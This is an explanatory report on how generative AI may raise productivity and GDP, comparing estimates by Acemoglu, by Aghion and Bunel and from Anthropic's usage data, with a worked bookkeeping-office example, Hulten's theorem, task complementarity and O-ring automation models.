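# Whether AI's economic gains come from many small automations or one leap, and how to measure them

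## Three questions about how AI changes an economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes an economy when people and firms use it to do work, such as answering customers, checking invoices, writing software or searching for new drugs. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the interest has centred on generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Economists disagree widely about how much extra output will follow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares a mild scenario for the United States with an extreme one. In the mild scenario, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) is 1.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, compared with 32 percent higher in the extreme scenario. The paper does not assign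 a probability to either.

People arguing about these numbers often have one of two pictures in mind. In one, AI takes over or speeds up small amounts of work across millions of workplaces, and the savings add up. In the other, AI crosses some threshold, usually the ability to do AI research itself, and economic output jumps. The contrast is useful, but it combines several disagreements, and someone can hold almost any mix of positions on them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range of economists' views to different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how much tasks depend on one another, how quickly AI spreads, whether firms reorganise around it, and whether it speeds up innovation.

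It helps to ask about breadth, timing and channel separately. The question of breadth is whether the gains arise in many kinds of work and many industries or in a few. The question of timing is whether they arrive smoothly or suddenly. The question of channel is whether AI raises output by doing ordinary work, such as payroll, or by speeding up the research that later makes ordinary work more productive.

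Broad change can be fast or very slow. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of all cognitive work (their term for management, professional, sales and office jobs) by 2030, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from AI doing ordinary work. Information technology was a slow case. Engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists credit to the technology came about fifty years later (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*).

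The research channel doesn't have to be sudden either. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the extra research in their extreme scenario would eventually raise the economy's stock of useful ideas by about 10 percent, but by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because discoveries take decades to accumulate. They think their model probably understates this channel, since it leaves out some of the ways research and automation feed each other. A sudden jump can also affect only a small part of the economy. If a new system translated legal documents flawlessly from the day of its release, translation agencies might lose most of their business within months, while national output would hardly change.

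People most often confuse what AI can do with what firms use it to do. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI can help with or perform 30 percent of the economy's work by the start of 2030, but firms use it in only 40 percent of the cases where they could, so it is used in 12 percent of the work. A sudden gain in ability would raise the 30 percent figure but not the 40 percent figure. Anton Korinek treats ability, spread and the gain in each sector as separate unknowns in remarks quoted in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

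The channels can also combine. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the same scenarios, describes the extreme scenario as likely to require both self-improving AI and quick adoption. On that account, research on AI would produce the new ability, and ordinary work would produce most of the output. Whether the gains "come from research" then depends on whether the question is about the ability or the output.

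### An accounts office, hour by hour

In a hypothetical office, five clerks keep the books of 40 small businesses. Each clerk works 40 hours a week, for a total of 200 hours. Each clerk's job is a bundle of tasks, or types of work. The tasks below come from O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, but the hours are invented.

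| Task | Hours a week before AI | Hours a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices with order forms | 60 | 50 |
| Reconciling bank transactions | 40 | 30 |
| Preparing payroll | 30 | 30 |
| Answering questions about accounts | 50 | 50 |
| Preparing financial statements | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 180 |

The office buys a tool that reads an invoice and proposes the order it belongs to. A clerk still checks and records every match, but in two thirds of the time. This is called augmentation, because a person still performs the task, but faster or better. The tool can read only half of the invoices because the rest arrive as creased paper, so the 60 hours fall to 50 instead of 40.

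The office also lets software reconcile a quarter of the bank transactions without a clerk. This is automation, which means a machine does the work in place of a person. Automation rarely takes over an entire task. Korinek and colleagues call each single performance of a task an "instance", and here AI performs some instances of reconciling while clerks perform the others.

A large saving on one task can be a small saving for the whole office. The tool cuts the time for each invoice it handles by a third. It handles half of the invoices, and invoices take up 30 percent of the office's hours, so the office saves 5 percent of its time (a third of a half of 30 percent). The bank software saves another 5 percent. Economists do a similar calculation for a whole economy, weighting each task by its share of spending.

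The office now counts as an adopter of AI, since adoption means using AI at all. Intensity of use is the amount of work for which a firm or worker uses AI. The office uses AI only in work that used to take 40 of the 200 hours, but a count of adopters would treat it the same as an office that used AI for nearly everything. Baily and colleagues cite Gallup survey figures that show the difference: half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

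Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. About 52 percent had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37 percent had done so in the previous week. Among those recent users, AI cut working time by an average of 3.8 percent, though roughly half saved almost no time. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent.

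### Where the freed hours go

The accounts office has freed 20 hours a week but has not yet produced more. Any increase in output depends on what the owner and the clerks do next.

The clerks could take on more clients. Keeping one client's books used to take five hours a week and now takes four and a half, so the same five clerks can serve 44 clients instead of 40. Output rises by 10 percent if four more businesses want a bookkeeper. Or the owner could keep the 40 clients and cut paid hours from 200 to 180. Labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, then rises by about 11 percent, but the office's output doesn't change, and the country produces more only once the person who lost those hours does useful work elsewhere. The clerks might instead spend the time on more careful records and longer calls with clients. That has value, but it enters the output figures only if clients pay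 more for it or statisticians adjust for the better quality. Finally, everyone might work at a gentler pace. The office would still pay for 200 hours and serve 40 clients, so its measured productivity would not change.

Real accountants seem to do a mixture. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and studied detailed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used generative AI served more clients each week and finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who did not. They also moved about 8.5 percent of their time from data entry to talking with clients and checking quality, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, according to the Journal of Accountancy. People who take up AI early may already be better organised, which could explain some of the gap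 between the groups.

The Korean survey is less encouraging. Suh and Oh asked users how much time they had saved and how much their output had changed, and found almost no relation between the two (a correlation of 0.008, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one). They conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. In a Danish study that the economist Anders Humlum co-wrote, users saved about 3 percent of their time, and more than 80 percent of workers said they put saved time into more work, as Tangermann reports in *You’ll Spit Take When You Hear How Little Time Workers Are Saving*. This can be reconciled with the Korean result, because a clerk can fill a freed hour with work that adds little to output. Humlum himself asks whether the next task in line is a productive one. Both studies rely on workers' own reports, so neither establishes how much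 output firms gained.

The cost of the software also matters, but labour productivity leaves it out. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures output relative to labour and capital combined, where capital includes equipment, buildings and software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates this with two firms that each dig a mile of trench a day. One employs ten people with hand tools, and the other employs two people and an excavator that costs as much as eight workers. The second firm has five times the labour productivity but the same TFP, because it spends the same amount to dig the same length of trench.

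The typical American bookkeeping clerk earned $24.36 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine, so the accounts office owner who cuts 20 hours saves about $490 a week in wages. If the AI tools cost $490 a week, labour productivity has risen by 11 percent but TFP has not risen. If they cost $50 a week, most of the saving is a gain in efficiency. Similarly, output per hour can rise faster than TFP in a country that spends heavily on AI equipment.

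### General-purpose technologies

So far the office has made a one-time saving. Whether savings keep coming depends partly on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. In a companion paper, *Generative AI* (2026), Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with the electric dynamo. Light bulbs raised productivity growth while homes and workplaces were installing them, but the effect faded once nearly everyone had them. The dynamo kept prompting new inventions, and growth stayed higher for longer.

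The dynamo is a general-purpose technology, economists' term for a technology that spreads widely, keeps improving, and leads its users to invent further products and ways of working. In the accounts office, one such invention might be a standard electronic invoice that every client agrees to send. The tool could then read all the invoices instead of half, which could double the saving on invoices without any improvement in the AI.

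Baily and colleagues distinguish a general-purpose technology from an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research itself cheaper or better, as the microscope did. This distinction matches the question of channel, and they find suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs in both categories. The evidence that it is widely used and steadily improving is fairly direct. On research, they cite rising numbers of AI patents, heavy use of AI by scientists and programmers, and company executives who mention AI and research together. These are signs that researchers are using AI, but they don't show that researchers discover more with it. Knowing that generative AI is a general-purpose technology would also tell us little about when most of the benefit will arrive, because firms first have to retrain staff and rebuild their procedures. Baily and colleagues expect this to take a long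 time.

### What each side expects to see

People who believe in broad automation, the spread of AI through ordinary tasks across many occupations and industries, point out that about 60 percent of US income goes to labour, most of it for work unrelated to research. They expect AI to handle more of that work each year, starting with programming and office jobs and reaching physical work later. On this view, most people would notice changes in hiring, wages and the content of jobs long before growth became extraordinary. They disagree sharply about how large the gains will be. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts that growth will eventually accelerate greatly, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest total gain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the midpoint of his estimates as about 1.25 percent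 over ten years.

Believers in a leap watch AI research instead. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, better AI adds to the supply of research labour, which can improve AI further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that this loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research labour. Economists disagree about whether the steps that AI cannot do would hold the loop back, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites models on both sides. Those who expect the loop to run disagree about how it would affect economic growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has said that he expects growth of about 5 percent a year until then.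 On his view, ordinary productivity statistics would not be evidence of safety, and any warning would have to come from tests of the AI systems themselves.

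## Adding up small savings across the economy

The case for broad automation depends on how savings on single tasks add up. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends the accounts office calculation to a whole economy. For small changes, the economy's productivity gain is the sum of the gains in each activity, with each gain weighted by that activity's share of spending.

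### Why spending is the weight

Suppose an economy spends $1,000 on all its work, including $20 on matching invoices. A new tool cuts the cost of matching the same invoices by 10 percent, which frees $2 worth of labour and equipment for other work. If those resources produce $2 worth of something else, total output rises by 0.2 percent with no extra labour or capital, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. This gain equals the task's cost share, or its fraction of total spending (2 percent), times the saving (10 percent). A 10 percent saving on a $200 task would have raised TFP by 2 percent.

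With many tasks, the contributions add up:

TFP gain ≈ (cost share of task 1 × saving on task 1) + (cost share of task 2 × saving on task 2) + …

The sum doesn't depend on how impressive the technology is or how essential the task is. Few offices could work without electricity, but a 10 percent cut in its cost is worth only 10 percent of what people spend on it.

The theorem applies only to small changes because large ones alter the spending shares. Suppose the cost of legal advice falls by 90 percent. If people buy the same amount of advice as before, they save 90 percent of what they used to spend on it. If they buy ten times as much, the gain is larger because the extra advice also has value. The old spending share isn't enough to predict how much they will buy.

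The formula also requires efficient markets, so that $2 worth of freed labour is worth $2 in its next use. This is roughly true where firms compete and people who lose hours soon find other work. If those people don't soon find work, the gain is smaller than the formula implies. The gain can also be larger, because a monopoly restricts its output to keep prices high, so an extra worker there adds more value than the wage.

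The sum covers a fixed set of tasks. A service that nobody could provide before has no share of existing spending, so it adds nothing to the total, however useful it is.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he had circulated as a draft in 2024. He multiplied four averages instead of adding up the savings from thousands of tasks one by one. Several later estimates follow his method.

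Of every $1,000 of output, he attributes $200 to exposed tasks, meaning those that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Firms would find AI profitable in 23 percent of that work, which leaves $46. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value of these tasks, or about $24.60, and the rest goes to capital such as offices and computers. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost, or about $6.60. TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years:

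0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu gave a shorter version of the calculation in Fortune (2024), combining 4.6 percent of tasks with an average gain of about 14 percent. The 4.6 percent is 20 percent times 23 percent, and the 14 percent matches a 27 percent saving on labour costs multiplied by labour's 53.5 percent share.

The total is easy to misread as an annual figure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, stressed that Acemoglu's total, then 0.71 percent, covered a decade, or 0.07 percent a year. The blogger would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible.

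### The same formula, ten times the gain

Aghion and Bunel (2024) arrived at almost exactly that annual figure in *AI and Growth*, using Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. In their central case, $600 of every $1,000 comes from exposed tasks, and AI is profitable in half of that work, or $300. Labour accounts for $171 of the $300, and AI saves 40 percent of it, or about $68. TFP therefore rises by 6.8 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.68 percentage points a year.

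MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from November 2026, compares the two groups of inputs. The last column below shows what happens to Acemoglu's total when only one input is changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's total with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
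| Share of exposed work where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

Because the inputs multiply, logarithms are the fairest way to divide up the gap. On that scale, exposure accounts for 47 percent of it, profitability 33 percent, the average saving 17 percent and labour's share 3 percent. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the economy's work AI will affect, which Acemoglu expects to be 4.6 percent and Aghion and Bunel expect to be 30 percent.

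Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20 percent comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, who rated individual tasks by whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs. Aghion and Bunel's figure of 60 percent comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, who scored whole occupations by how far AI's applications overlap with the abilities each occupation requires. This method counts all the work in an exposed occupation as exposed, including the parts that AI can't do. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60 percent isn't a share of GDP, but they expect the two to be similar. This assumption is weak, and it accounts for the largest part of the gap.

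Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also draws on task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but finds that 40 percent of labour income is exposed, compared with Acemoglu's 20 percent. Using the higher figure with his other three inputs would double his total to about 1.3 percent.

**Profitability.** The 23 percent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, or software that interprets images. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system costs to build and maintain. Svanberg and colleagues made this comparison for 414 visual tasks across American firms and found that automation would be profitable for tasks that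 account for 23 percent of the wages paid for visual work. Visual tasks make up only about 1.6 percent of pay in American businesses, so Acemoglu's figure for the whole economy is based on a small and unusual part of it.

Aghion and Bunel object that the 23 percent estimate assumes fixed costs for a decade, and that computer vision may differ from generative AI. They adjust only for costs, using a simulation by Svanberg and colleagues in which vision systems become 10, 20 or 50 percent cheaper every year. Aghion and Bunel cite evidence that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and conclude that AI would be profitable in about half of exposed work after ten years.

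This adjustment is less reliable than it appears because the simulation models the cost of the whole system, including engineers and data. Cheaper computing alone barely changed the results of Svanberg and colleagues. Even when they assumed free computing, free data and minimal engineering, automation was cost-effective for tasks that account for only 49 percent of the wages. To reach 50 percent at the level of single firms, nearly every part of the system has to become much cheaper.

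Svanberg and colleagues assumed that each firm builds its own system. If one system could instead do a given task for the entire economy, automation would be worth its cost for 88 percent of the wages. They doubted that vendors would reach this scale soon, because a system that finds broken bones on X-rays may not find cancer on ultrasound images, and because bringing many firms onto one platform is slow and expensive. Generative AI weakens the first reason, since a bakery can subscribe to a general model that somebody else has paid to build. The 23 percent figure is therefore probably too low for generative AI, although the second reason still holds because the bakery has to fit the model into its routine.

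The figure also treats automation as a yes-or-no choice. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, models firms that choose how accurate a system to use and how much of each task to automate. If fully automating a task would cost too much, a firm might still automate the simple cases and leave the difficult ones to people.

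To estimate AI's cost savings, Acemoglu averaged a 14 percent gain among customer-service workers and a 40 percent gain in professional writing. He left out a 56 percent gain among programmers because that experiment tested one narrow task. Aghion and Bunel included the programmers and used 25 percent for customer service, which they describe as the gain after the first few months, bringing the average to 40 percent. Both papers treat a rise in output per hour as an equal fall in cost. This overstates the savings, because someone who produces 40 percent more an hour spends only 29 percent less time on each item.

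Aghion and Bunel took their 57 percent figure for labour's share from Acemoglu. It reproduces the 0.71 percent total in his first draft, so this part of the gap reflects a revision rather than a disagreement.

Aghion and Bunel also tried the lowest and highest inputs they thought reasonable, which gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The 0.68 they call a median comes from one chosen set of inputs, so there is no particular reason to think it is the most likely value. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) reports in *奇跡か伝説か* that three economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also started from Acemoglu's method and estimated 0.3 to 0.9 points a year.

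### Easy tasks, new tasks and harmful tasks

Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high, because the early experiments tested easy tasks. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success and many successful examples for AI to learn from. Hard tasks depend on context and often have no objective measure of success. A doctor who treats a patient with several illnesses, for example, may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. In his first draft, Acemoglu allowed for smaller savings on hard tasks, which reduced the total from 0.71 percent to less than 0.55 percent. That is equivalent to cutting the average saving from 27 percent to about 21 percent.

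He is right that the experiments used well-defined work, but correcting for this affects his total much less than the choice of exposure figure does. If AI were as useful for hard tasks as for easy ones, his total would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points over the decade, whereas tripling the exposed share would add more than 1.3 points.

New tasks could matter more. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the working paper, begins with Acemoglu's list of ways AI can raise productivity: taking over tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving machines in already automated tasks, and creating new tasks. His headline figure covers only the first two. An economist who applied such a formula to electricity in 1900 would have counted cheaper lighting and factory power, but not the radio.

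In June 2026, Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that new tasks are the real way for AI to complement people, and he pointed out that podcasts had greatly expanded the demand for news. But he thinks the public has accepted what the leading AI companies offer without asking for an alternative that creates such tasks. If he is wrong about where the technology is heading, his estimate is too low, and no one could tell from its four inputs.

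New tasks can also do harm. Acemoglu's example is designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Suppose a firm pays $1 million for software that keeps people scrolling longer than they would like, and the users then pay for an app that blocks it. Both payments can add to GDP, though the users would be better off if neither product existed. The assumption of efficient markets fails here because the software's price doesn't include the harm it causes. GDP could then rise by more than well-being, or rise while well-being fell.

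### Can the inputs grow?

A more basic objection is that all these numbers describe the AI of 2023. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one Anthropic derived from records of how people use its AI model, Claude. Both calculations use the same accounting framework and cover a similar breadth of tasks, but Anthropic's assumes much larger time savings on each task and yields 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. People mostly use Claude for work where they expect it to help, so the savings may not extend to other exposed work. Even so, 27 percent is hard to defend as the limit on savings for a whole decade.

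Acemoglu conceded in Fortune in 2024 that AI might soon handle more than 4.6 percent of tasks or transform science, but he thought this unlikely. His estimates had hardly changed by June 2026, when Lichtenberg reported them as about 5 percent of tasks and a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He considers current models too weak at judgement and at connecting ideas across fields. This is a forecast about the technology, and the formula can't support it because AI's future abilities are an input to the formula.

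The inputs also tend to rise together. A better, cheaper model can attempt more tasks and is worth buying for more of them. If exposure doubled to 40 percent and the profitable share doubled to 46 percent, Acemoglu's total would quadruple to 2.7 percent without any larger saving on a single task. But Svanberg and colleagues found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise linearly. Large firms with many similar cases automate first, and the small firms that follow have so few cases each that a system has to be very cheap to pay for itself. Rapid progress in AI could therefore spread through the economy at a fairly steady pace.

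Savings can keep growing after a firm automates a task. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from people to machines when the machines become just as cheap, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that the gap between the two rates of improvement has been at least 5 percentage points a year across the economy. At that rate, a machine would do the task for about 39 percent less than a person ten years after the switch, and about 63 percent less after twenty. A formula with one fixed saving per task misses this growth unless the user revises the saving. The effect on the whole economy still depends on the task's share of total spending, and for many products that share shrinks as the cost falls.

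### Capital and research

TFP leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity encourages. When workers and machines produce more, buying more equipment becomes more profitable, and output rises further. In a standard growth model where capital eventually keeps pace with output, the final gain in GDP equals the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60 percent, Acemoglu's 0.66 percent TFP gain becomes a 1.1 percent GDP gain, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent becomes about 11 percent. This helps explain why Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by 1 to 1.5 percent but TFP by only about half as much. However, people have to give up some consumption to pay for the extra equipment.

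Faster research is a more serious omission. Aghion and Bunel say they count only AI's effect on the production of goods and services. They expect that effect to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas help with generating ideas could permanently raise the growth rate. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. They caution that scientists still have to make and test the millions of materials that such a system suggests. Because they leave out this effect on research, they describe their estimate as a possible lower bound, though they add that a lack of competition among AI suppliers could make the real figure lower.

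Acemoglu disagrees with Aghion and Bunel about how much AI will save in ordinary work, but neither side's main calculations include gains from automated research. A low estimate from this formula is therefore weak evidence against an economic leap through such research.

### How broad a large gain has to be

The formula does set useful limits for ordinary work. To raise TFP by 10 percent in a decade, AI would have to affect 69 percent of the economy's work if it saves 14.4 percent of the cost of each task it affects, as Acemoglu assumes. It would have to affect 44 percent if it saves 22.8 percent, as Aghion and Bunel assume. If AI eliminated labour costs wherever firms used it, about 19 percent would be enough. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's work at less than half the previous cost, and TFP rises by 13.4 percent in six years.

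Many small savings can add up to a large one. A hundred tasks that each take 0.1 percent of spending make up a tenth of the economy. A 30 percent saving on each would raise total factor productivity by 3 percent, with each task contributing 0.03 percent. A researcher who looked at only one of these tasks would see almost no effect on the economy.

Automating a single task that takes a small share of spending adds little to the economy unless people find enormous new uses for that task. If the task takes 0.5 percent of spending and AI makes it free, the economy gains about 0.5 percent once. Research takes only a few percent of spending in rich countries, so if AI did the same research at no cost, the direct saving would be no larger than that. Automated research would transform the economy only if its discoveries made many other tasks cheaper or created products that people value highly.

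## When tasks depend on one another

Real tasks depend on one another, but the sums in the previous section treat them as separate, so a saving on invoices is worth the same whatever happens to payroll. A lawyer who can draft a contract in seconds may still have to wait a week for the client's instructions, and a bookkeeper who lets software post the transactions may take longer to explain the accounts. This dependence usually makes the first few automations in a job less valuable and the last few more valuable.

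### Weak links

A weak link is a task that limits total output because the other tasks cannot make up for it. How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily production shifts from one task to another when their relative costs change. Economists often assume that this elasticity, here called s, is the same for every pair of tasks. The cost of producing one unit of output is then

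cost = (sum of share × task cost^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

Each task's share is its fraction of initial spending, and each task's cost starts at 1. When s is below 1, the tasks are complements. When s is 0, producers need the tasks in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels however cheap frames become. When s is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches as s nears 1.

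Suppose AI makes half of all tasks, measured by cost, free. If s is 0, producers still have to pay for the other half, so the total cost falls to one half of its original level. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half of a program's running time cannot be reduced, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. If s is 0.5, the total cost falls to one quarter, because producers use more of the free tasks and less of the others. As s approaches 1, the cost falls towards zero.

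The table shows how much the total cost falls when half of all tasks become cheaper by different amounts.

| Elasticity (s) | Half of tasks 10% cheaper | Half of tasks 90% cheaper | Half of tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 52% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 57% | 75% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 68% | approaches 100% |

The elasticity hardly matters when savings are small, which is why Hulten's theorem doesn't need to include it. It also barely affects the estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply a saving of 22.8 percent on 30 percent of the economy's work, which lowers costs by 6.8 percent if s is 0 and by 7.5 percent if s is 1. The elasticity becomes important when AI makes a large part of the economy's work very cheap.

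Measuring speed instead of savings can also exaggerate the difference between tools. A tool that does a task ten times faster saves 90 percent of the time, and one that does it a hundred times faster saves 99 percent. When s is 0, the second tool's gain is only a tenth larger. Spending shares also change as tasks get cheaper. If s is 0.5 and half of all tasks become 90 percent cheaper, those tasks' share of spending falls from 50 to 24 percent. Cutting their cost by another 10 percent then lowers the total by about 2.4 percent, whereas the same cut at the start would have lowered it by 5 percent.

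The remaining tasks become more valuable to automate as fewer remain. With s at 0, making half of all tasks free doubles output. Output doubles again at 75 percent, and going from 90 to 95 percent also doubles it, from ten times the original level to twenty. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after people have automated the vast majority of weak links. He notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

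Even these figures hold only if the people who lose their old tasks can do the remaining ones. If half of all tasks became free but nobody who used to do them could do anything else, output would not rise when s is 0, and it would double instead of quadrupling when s is 0.5. A country might therefore get much less from AI in the first few years than after people have retrained.

### How large is the elasticity?

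Economists mostly infer the elasticity between tasks, s, from indirect evidence. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 as their main value, starting from studies of the elasticity between capital and labour. A review of these studies puts the average at 0.3, and two more recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits on s because the capital-labour elasticity includes two responses to higher wages. Firms can cut back on tasks that need people, and they can also give some of those tasks to machines, but s includes only the first response.

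They also look at what American businesses pay for computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses would have bought so much more of it that its share of income rose. Instead, information technology's share fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. This is decent evidence that computing complements other work, but the share had risen from about 3.7 percent in the late 1990s, when computing was also getting cheaper. New uses can evidently raise computing's share for several years even as prices fall, and many forecasts of AI's effects cover a similar period.

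In January 2026, Anthropic tested how much the elasticity matters for its estimate based on Claude's usage records. Its main estimate is an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, assuming an elasticity of 1 between the tasks within each occupation. The estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points with an elasticity of 0.5, and rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 with an elasticity of 1.5. Teaching is an example of the low case, because AI can help teachers plan lessons faster without shortening their time in class. When Anthropic also allowed for the tasks that Claude fails at, the low estimate fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

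Anthropic's calculation allows for weak links only within occupations, so it counts faster programming as a full gain for the economy even if the finished software waits months for legal approval. On the other hand, it assumes no improvement in any task that rarely appears in the records.

For extreme changes, the estimated gain in output depends almost entirely on the elasticity. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes Matthew Barnett's estimate of how much output would grow if AI multiplied the remote workforce by a thousand. He used a language model to classify tasks, and it rated about 34 percent of them as possible to do remotely. He then used the shift to remote work during the COVID pandemic to judge how easily remote work can replace work done in person. Output rises 300-fold with an optimistic elasticity of 10, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 3 with a pessimistic 0.5. The pandemic is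 a doubtful guide to the elasticity because it showed that many people could do the same tasks from home, not that an economy can make do with fewer on-site tasks.

Some people think this approach exaggerates weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and traces the disagreement to different views of how general AI will become. Jones and Tonetti allow for new kinds of work, but they treat it as new ways of doing old tasks. This works well for farming, where people have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. It is harder to describe a video game as a new way of doing an old task, and Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that a model with new products would be worth exploring.

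A low elasticity limits growth only while some tasks still need people. If AI and robots could do every task cheaply, people would no longer be a weak link, whatever the value of s. Much of the argument over weak links is therefore about whether a few tasks will still need people for decades.

### When quality multiplies

So far this report has treated tasks only as cheap or expensive. Tasks can also be done well or badly, and in some work one task done badly ruins the rest. The economist Michael Kremer modeled such work in 1993 by multiplying the quality of its tasks together. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use the same idea to study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks.

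Suppose a consultant's report involves ten tasks, each done at 90 percent quality, and the quality of the report is the product of the ten, or 35 percent. A machine then takes over five of the tasks and does them at 86 percent, which gives the consultant twice as long for each of the other five. If doubling the time halves the shortfall, those five rise to 95 percent, and the report improves slightly, to 36 percent. A manager who compared the consultant with the machine one task at a time would have rejected the machine for all ten. If the machine matched the consultant at 90 percent, the report would reach 46 percent.

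Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend that time on difficult diagnoses. *Automation Enables Specialization* provides some direct evidence from a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and collect the payment. When they only had to scan, they scanned over 10 percent faster, and the researchers ruled out learning and differences between customers as explanations. Scanning is simple and easy to time, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether a lawyer with more time gives better advice.

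Because task qualities multiply, firms may also adopt machines in bundles. If a perfect report is worth $1,000, the consultant's report is worth $349, ignoring the value of any freed time. Each machine does one task at 99 percent quality and costs $50 per report. The first machine raises the report's value by a tenth, or $35, so it isn't worth buying on its own. The tenth machine also raises the value by a tenth, but by then the report is worth $822, so it adds $82. All ten machines add $556 and cost $500.

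If the machines reached only 98 percent, all ten would add $468, and the firm would buy none. A one-percentage-point improvement therefore takes this firm from no automation to complete automation. Gans and Goldfarb show more generally that steady improvement in the machines can lead firms to automate several tasks at once. Profit changes little when the firm switches, because the machines cost nearly as much as they add. But the quality of the report rises sharply, and the amount of human work it requires falls sharply.

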